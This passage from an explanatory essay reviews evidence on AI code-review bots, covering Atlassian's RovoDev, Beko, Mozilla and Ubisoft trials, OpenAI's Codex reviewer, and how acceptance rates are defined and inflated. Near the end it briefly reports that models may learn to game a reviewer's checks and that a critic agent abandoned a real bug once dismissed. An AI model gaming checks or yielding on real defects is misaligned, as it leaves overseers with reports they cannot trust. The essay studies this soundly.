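An experienced colleague may know all three without looking anything up. Zhong and colleagues classed comments that pass on such knowledge, like project conventions or the new name of a class, as knowledge transfer. These comments made up 4% to 6% of those written by people and were rare among those written by AI reviewers. Developers adopted 75.8% of the suggestions people made in them, a higher share than for any other type of comment. The comment the discount change needs, "we already have `to_cents` for this", is knowledge transfer.

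A machine reviewer has to search. In the invented shop, an ordinary text search would be enough:

```
$ grep -rnE "cents|quantize|ROUND_" shop/
shop/discounts.py:1:def _round_to_cents(amount):
shop/discounts.py:2:    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
shop/money.py:14:def to_cents(amount):
shop/money.py:15:    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
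```

The search works because both functions have "cents" in their names and call `quantize`. If the older function had been called `normalise` and had rounded by multiplying and dividing, the search would return nothing useful. The reviewer would have to read `shop/money.py`, and would need a reason to open it.

Some bots, including CodeRabbit, build a map of which parts of the code depend on which. The map works well for finding what a change might break, but it is poorly suited to finding duplicates because it only records existing links. `_round_to_cents` has no link to `to_cents`, so a reviewer that follows calls outwards from the diff could visit every function connected to the change without reaching `to_cents`.

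A reviewer that finds the older function still has to compare it with the new one. If `to_cents` rounded exact halves to the nearest even cent, replacing the new helper with it would change some prices, so acting on a comment about duplication would introduce a functional defect. Even identical code may be separate for good reason. A shop might round tax and discounts the same way today but expect the law to change the tax rule. A careful reviewer would therefore name the existing function, say whether the two behave identically, and ask whether future changes should apply to both.

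A team could instruct the reviewer to search for existing code that does the same job as each new function, and to report the closest match even if the new function should stay. This makes it harder for the reviewer to skip the search and lets a developer quickly judge the quality of the search. None of these studies tested such an instruction. It would also produce a comment for every new function, so a bot should probably show only the close matches.

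After a tool flags a maintainability problem, the developer still has to agree to fix it. In the CodeRabbit data, developers accepted 38.7% of comments about the organisation of code and rejected 30.7% as reasonable but unwanted. A developer in a hurry is likely to leave something as small as a two-line helper alone.

People miss duplication too. In 61 of the 179 pull requests that Crupi and colleagues studied, ChatGPT commented on cloned, outdated or unneeded code that no human reviewer had mentioned. One comment noted that a class imported two different string utilities that did much the same thing. The researchers did not judge these comments separately, but of all the ChatGPT comments that had no human match and that they could judge, fewer than half were meaningful, so the 61 cases overstate what people had missed. *More Code, Less Reuse* measured more duplication in agents' pull requests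 than in people's, and also found that reviewers tended to be more neutral or positive in tone about agents' contributions. Tone is weak evidence of what reviewers noticed, but it doesn't suggest that they were noticing the extra duplication and objecting to it.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have run a review loop on coding agents' drafts and measured whether the resulting code was easier to maintain. Self-Refine came close in 2023, improving GPT-4's scores for code readability, but it worked on short programs. Li and colleagues counted maintainability problems in patches after revision, though mainly to compare teams of reviewers with single reviewers. The other evidence concerns review comments, which improve code only if someone acts on them correctly.

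A direct experiment would take agents' drafts that already pass their tests and assign each to self-review, fresh-context review, cross-model review or, as a control, no review. Maintainers would then judge the drafts, as maintainers did for METR, without knowing which had been reviewed.

Maintainers' opinions vary, so a better measure would be how the next change to the code turns out. The experiment with two systems that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite measured structure this way. For the discount change, the follow-up task could be to adopt a new rounding rule. A developer or a fresh agent would edit `to_cents`, and a hidden test would check whether discounted prices followed the new rule. They would follow it if the review loop had removed the duplicate; otherwise, the maintainability problem would have become a functional defect that a test can count.

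## What acceptance rates from deployed tools show

Companies that run review bots usually report an acceptance rate, the share of comments that developers act on or agree with. Their systems already record what happened to each comment, while finding out how the next change to a piece of code turns out can take months. Published rates range from under 1% to nearly 74%. Much of that spread comes from what each study counted, though some bots are also better than others.

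### Atlassian's RovoDev

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a year in which Atlassian used its review bot, RovoDev, on its own code. Atlassian makes the project tracker Jira and the code-hosting service Bitbucket. The bot posted over 54,000 comments across more than 1,900 repositories. All the researchers work for Atlassian.

The bot produces a review in five steps:

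1. **Gather.** When someone opens a pull request, the bot collects the diff, the title and description, and the linked Jira issue.
2. **Draft.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives this material along with Atlassian's guidelines on what to look for in code and tests and how to word a comment. It then drafts comments. To protect customers' data, Atlassian did not train this model on their code.
3. **Check the facts.** GPT-4o-mini decides whether each draft comment is true of the change, and the bot drops those that fail.
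4. **Predict the response.** A small model called ModernBERT drops comments that developers are unlikely to act on. Atlassian trained it on more than 50,000 earlier RovoDev comments, each labelled with whether it had led to a code change.
5. **Post.** The remaining comments appear on the pull request, where people decide what to do about them.

In tests on past changes, the ModernBERT filter improved the comments far more than the fact check did.

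Developers changed the code after 38.70% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human reviewers' comments. A comment counted if developers changed the lines it was attached to and resolved the issue in the next commit (a saved set of edits). The paper doesn't explain how resolved issues were distinguished from lines that had merely changed. Both figures cover only a few days in July 2025, not the whole year.

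The comparison with human reviewers probably makes the bot look better than it is. ModernBERT had already filtered out the comments that developers were likely to ignore, while the human comments would have included questions that needed no change. ModernBERT also learned from the same outcome that the acceptance rate measures, so a high rate partly shows that it can predict which comments developers will act on. If developers tended to ignore remarks about duplicated helpers, the filter would learn to drop those remarks, and the acceptance rate would rise.

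Atlassian also reports that RovoDev cut the median time to merge a pull request by 30.8% and the number of human comments by 35.6%. Both figures come from comparing pull requests with and without RovoDev comments in the same repositories between January and July 2025.

| | With RovoDev comments | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 43,633 | 42,981 |
| Median hours from opening to merge | 14.35 | 20.73 |
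| Average human comments | 2.87 | 4.45 |

(The totals in the paper don't fit together well. At the reported average of 2.1 comments per pull request, 54,000 comments would cover only about 26,000 pull requests.)

Pull requests weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, the bot might leave no comments on a change to a tricky configuration file that people then discuss for days. To check for such differences, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared all pull requests in the enabled repositories over the 52 weeks before the bot's wide release and the 24 weeks after it. Merge times and human comments fell significantly, though the paper doesn't report how large either drop was in this analysis.

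The second comparison avoids the bias that comes from the bot commenting on only some pull requests. But it has no comparison group of repositories without the bot, so it can't separate the bot's effect from the effects of other changes at Atlassian around the same time, such as better coding assistants. Human comments may have fallen because the bot had already raised the same points, or because reviewers read less carefully, expecting the bot to catch problems.

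### Earlier trials at Beko, Mozilla and Ubisoft

In November 2023, Beko, a home appliance maker, started using a bot built on the open-source Qodo PR-Agent and GPT-4. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied three of the company's software projects. Beko required the author of each pull request to label every comment before closing it. Authors labelled 73.8% of 1,408 bot comments "Resolved", which was supposed to mean they had implemented the suggestion. The rate was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

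Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have clicked "Resolved" without making the suggested change. Their count of commits suggests that this was common. About 1,040 comments were marked "Resolved", but the pull requests received only 88 commits between the bot's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after that. If all 157 commits were responses to the bot, each would have had to address between six and seven of these comments on average, which is more than the average of 3.65 comments the bot left per pull request.

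The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after Beko introduced the bot. It rose in two of the projects and fell by about half in the third. Human comments barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.28 per pull request. Cihan and colleagues think pull request authors were spending extra time on the bot's comments, which is plausible, but much of the data comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. At Atlassian, merge times fell. Neither study had a control group, so a team can't tell from them whether a bot will speed up or slow down its reviews.

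Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, gave 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft a tool called RevMate, which used GPT-4o to draft comments. Reviewers decided which drafts the code's author would see. They could publish a draft, edit it first, or ignore it and say why. Over 587 reviews, they published 8.1% of the drafts they evaluated at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft.

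The rates rise to 23.0% and 28.3% if they include drafts that reviewers chose not to publish but marked as useful tips. At Ubisoft, 410 of the 1,185 drafts were counted as rejected only because the reviewer opened them and moved on. Excluding those drafts raises the 7.2% rate to 11.0%.

At Ubisoft, 74% of the RevMate comments that reviewers chose to publish led to a revision, about the same as for human comments (73%). Only about 5% of all the comments RevMate drafted led to a revision, because reviewers published few of them.

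Reviewers at both companies published about 18% of the drafts about refactoring and about 5% of those about functional problems. Developers responding to CodeRabbit's comments accepted the two kinds at nearly the same rate. The difference may exist because an experienced reviewer can judge a suggested name at a glance but needs time to verify a claimed bug. Reviewers published only about 45 refactoring drafts in total, so this is modest evidence that machines give better advice on maintainability than on bugs.

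### Public projects and vendors' claims

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often developers acted on comments from review tools run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks. The study covered 4,486 comments by four tools and 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods. GPT-4.1 classified each comment by whether it contained a specific suggestion, and o3-mini then checked whether later edits to the file had carried out at least part of it. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the two models correctly identified whether developers had acted on a valid suggestion about 91.5% of the time.

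Developers acted on 60.0% of the human comments. The rates were 0.9% and 4.2% for the two tools that comment on a whole file, and 6.5% and 19.2% for the two that comment on particular lines. The 19.2% rate was for an early open-source reviewer from CodeRabbit. Developers later modified the file in 42.5% of the cases where this tool had commented, so a study that counted any later change to the file as a success would have reported a rate more than twice as high.

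These were early tools, and the reviews used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About 40% of the comments from the most popular one contained no specific suggestion. Sun and colleagues also excluded more than 12,000 comments that were not in English, nearly all from that tool. The low rates are therefore a poor guide to current bots, although with any bot, a file can change without the developer having followed the advice.

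*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) starts from a claim by Qodo, which sells a review bot, that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. The study examined agents' pull requests in public projects. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only bots had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from this that bots should not replace human reviewers.

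The vendor's figure and the merge rates are both weak evidence about review quality. A pull request without human comments may have needed none, or nobody may have read it. Maintainers may ignore a pull request they have no interest in merging, in which case the lack of human comments isn't why it wasn't merged. When a bot's review correctly leads a project to reject bad code, the bot's merge rate falls.

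The study also argues that noisy comments contributed to the failures. In 60.2% of the 98 unmerged pull requests that only bots had commented on, fewer than about a third of the comments contained keywords linked to serious problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor performance. But the researchers did not calculate the same ratio for merged pull requests, so they can't show that the unmerged ones had noisier reviews. Keywords are also a crude test, since a useful comment like "This should be `<=`, because codes work on their expiry date" might well count as noise because it contains none of them.

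### OpenAI's figures for its Codex reviewer

OpenAI reports a higher rate for its own reviewer, described in the post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025). Developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account. That figure doesn't cover the more than 100,000 pull requests a day that the reviewer handles from outside the company. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) says that the reviewer checks every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive.

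All these figures come from people who built the tool and describe its use by their colleagues. Reactions are an especially weak measure because few people may leave them; at Atlassian, engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI favoured precision over recall to keep developers' trust. That is reasonable, but it tends to raise the acceptance rate even if the bot finds no more of the real problems.

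### How each study defines acceptance

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) observes that industrial studies of these bots differ mainly in what they count as evidence of usefulness. It cites a resolution rate of about 40% for AutoCommenter, Google's tool for enforcing its written coding rules. That is close to RovoDev's 38.7%, but the rates are not comparable because the studies in this table measure different things.

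| Study | What counts as acceptance | Out of which comments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues, Beko | Author labels the comment "Resolved" | Labelled comments on merged pull requests | 73.8% |
| ZenML, OpenAI | Author changes code in response | Comments inside OpenAI | 52.7% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, Atlassian | Developer changes the flagged lines and resolves the issue in the next commit | Comments left after filtering | 38.7% |
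| Lin and colleagues, CodeRabbit | Developer's reply accepts the comment | Comments with a reply | 36.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues, several bots | Final code is closer to the suggestion than to the original | Suggestions with replacement code | 16.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, GitHub Actions | Later edits carry out at least part of the suggestion | First comments in English on merged pull requests | 0.9% to 19.2% |
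| Olewicki and colleagues, Mozilla and Ubisoft | Reviewer publishes the draft | Drafts that reviewers evaluated | 8.1% and 7.2% |

A small example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a bot leaves ten comments on pull requests at the invented shop, and developers respond like this:

| Comment and response | Number | Label | Flagged line changed? | Advice followed? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
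| Right. The developer edits the line. | 2 | Resolved | Yes | Yes | "Fixed" |
| Right, asks for a test of the last valid day. The developer adds one below the flagged line. | 1 | Resolved | No | Yes | None |
| Wrong. The developer renames a variable on that line for another reason. | 2 | Resolved | Yes | No | None |
| Trivial. The developer clicks "Resolved" to clear it. | 1 | Resolved | No | No | None |
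| Wrong. The developer explains why. | 4 | Won't fix | No | No | "No, because..." |

The same bot has an acceptance rate of 60% when measured by label, 40% by changes to the flagged line, and 30% by whether the developer followed the advice. Among the six comments with replies, the rate is 33%.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) tested the line-change measure on artificial revision histories, where the researchers knew whether each problem was still present. The measure marked 460 of 631 unresolved problems (73%) as resolved, often because of a cosmetic edit to the line. It also missed real fixes that added code around the flagged line without changing the line itself. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so that error rate doesn't apply to real projects, but both kinds of mistake could easily occur in them.

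Asking the developer avoids guessing from the diff, but developers' actions and labels depend on their working circumstances as well as on whether the comment was right. In *Understanding the Limits of Automated Evaluation for Code Review Bots in Practice*, Karakaya, Torun and colleagues (2026) returned to Beko and used 2,604 labelled comments to examine whether "fixed" and "won't fix" labels can serve as ground truth, the answers researchers use to grade an automated judge. If the shop has to release its discount feature that afternoon, a developer may mark the duplicated helper "won't fix" while agreeing that it is a duplicate. A judge that calls the comment correct would then disagree with the label, but that would not show that the judge was wrong.

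### Wrong comments accepted and real problems missed

Developers can act on a mistaken comment. One Atlassian engineer called a RovoDev suggestion incorrect but said it had "highlighted something worth commenting in the code itself". If the engineer then added an explanation on that line, the acceptance rate could count the false alarm as a success. That would be harmless and perhaps useful, but the rate would rise just as much if a developer trusted a mistaken comment and broke working code.

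The rate also gives every comment the same weight, so correcting a typo counts as much as fixing a security hole. When Cihan and colleagues asked 22 Beko developers to rate the importance of the bot's findings on a five-point scale, 14 answered 2 or 3. A team could learn more by recording the severity of each accepted comment, though someone other than the bot would have to judge the severity.

Acceptance rates can't show what a bot missed, because they cover only the comments it made. Atlassian has some evidence of what RovoDev missed, from a test on 1,468 past pull requests where people had left useful comments. RovoDev made at least one comment that matched a human reviewer's in both place and meaning on only 7% of them. Although its comments prompted changes almost as often as people's did, it raised few of the same points. Many of its other comments may have been worthwhile, and the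 test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed.

A bot's acceptance rate can rise even when developers accept fewer of its comments. Suppose developers accept 39 of a bot's 100 comments. Its makers then add a filter that removes 60 of the 100, including 14 that developers would have accepted. The acceptance rate rises from 39% to 62.5%, but accepted comments fall from 39 to 25. Developers may well prefer getting fewer comments, even though fewer problems get fixed.

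### When a coding agent answers the bot

An acceptance rate is informative only if whoever receives the comments can tell good ones from bad ones. Let `p` be the bot's precision, `g` the share of right comments that the recipient accepts, and `w` the share of wrong comments that the recipient accepts. Then:

`acceptance rate = p·g + (1 − p)·w`

If `g` and `w` are equal, the precision cancels out and the acceptance rate can't be used to judge the bot. The table compares two invented recipients, a selective developer and a compliant agent.

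| Recipient | Accepts right comments | Accepts wrong comments | Rate at 50% precision | Rate at 70% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective developer | 80% | 10% | 45% | 59% |
| Compliant agent | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 93.5% |

When the bot improves, the developer's acceptance rate rises by 14 points and the agent's by one point. A company's acceptance rate could therefore rise sharply when it moves from human authors to agents, even if the reviews did not improve.

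There is little data on how compliant real agents are. Qiu and Gill saw a critic agent give up on a real bug because the reviewer dismissed it, which suggests that agents sometimes yield without a good reason, but they did not measure how often an author agent accepts bad advice. Imbue (2026), an AI company, describes experiments in which one agent reviewed a patch and another, the fixer, acted on the comments. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a program repeated its setup on every call because it never recorded that the setup was finished. The fixer added the missing line, which improved the code but did not affect the benchmark's tests. In other cases, the fixer's changes turned a failing patch into a passing one. Imbue also warns that review can make correct code worse. An acceptance rate would count all three kinds of edit as successes.

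Stricter rules for counting only partly solve this. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) has a model judge whether later changes directly addressed a bot's comment, and tells it to ignore coincidental ones. The change must be in the same file or a closely related area, and must either do precisely what the bot suggested or come with an acknowledgement such as "fixed". A compliant agent's changes would easily meet these criteria, because the agent does what the bot suggests and often says so.

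At OpenAI, the reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model, so the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely too much on the reviewer and that models may learn to game its checks. A company could test compliance more directly by mixing deliberately wrong comments into a bot's reviews and counting how many the agent accepts. This would give a value for `w` before the company let agents act on reviews unsupervised.

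### Reverts, rework and later fixes

What happens to code after merging is better evidence of whether review bots help than what happens to their comments. Some of this data exists, but mostly for other questions. He et al. found that reverts fell slightly at a company as bot reviews spread to most of its pull requests. But AI-written code, reviewers' workloads and the number of new repositories were also changing, so the bot's own effect is unknown.

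*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged pull requests from five coding agents in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. It measured reverts and churn, or how much of the code people rewrote within 90 days. Compared with the same baseline, the odds of a revert were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst. The expected surge in rewriting did not appear within that period. The study did not compare reviewed with unreviewed code, but differences between agents could distort such a comparison. Which bot reviews a pull request often depends on which agent wrote it, so a bot could appear to prevent reverts because it reviews a better agent's code.

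*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) measures rework using pairs of pull requests that touch the same files. Annotators decide whether the later one is a "direct fix", meaning that it repairs a defect or incomplete behaviour left by the earlier one. Changing `<` to `<=` in July after customers complained would be a direct fix of the discount change. Replacing `_round_to_cents` with `to_cents` before the duplicate rounding rule caused any trouble would count only as related work. The measure would therefore catch the functional defect but not the maintainability problem, unless the duplication later produced wrong prices.

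A company could test whether a bot prevents such fixes by switching it on for a random half of its pull requests and counting reverts and direct fixes in each half over the following months. None of these deployment studies did this. Atlassian had tens of thousands of pull requests in suitable repositories, which might have been enough to detect a modest effect.
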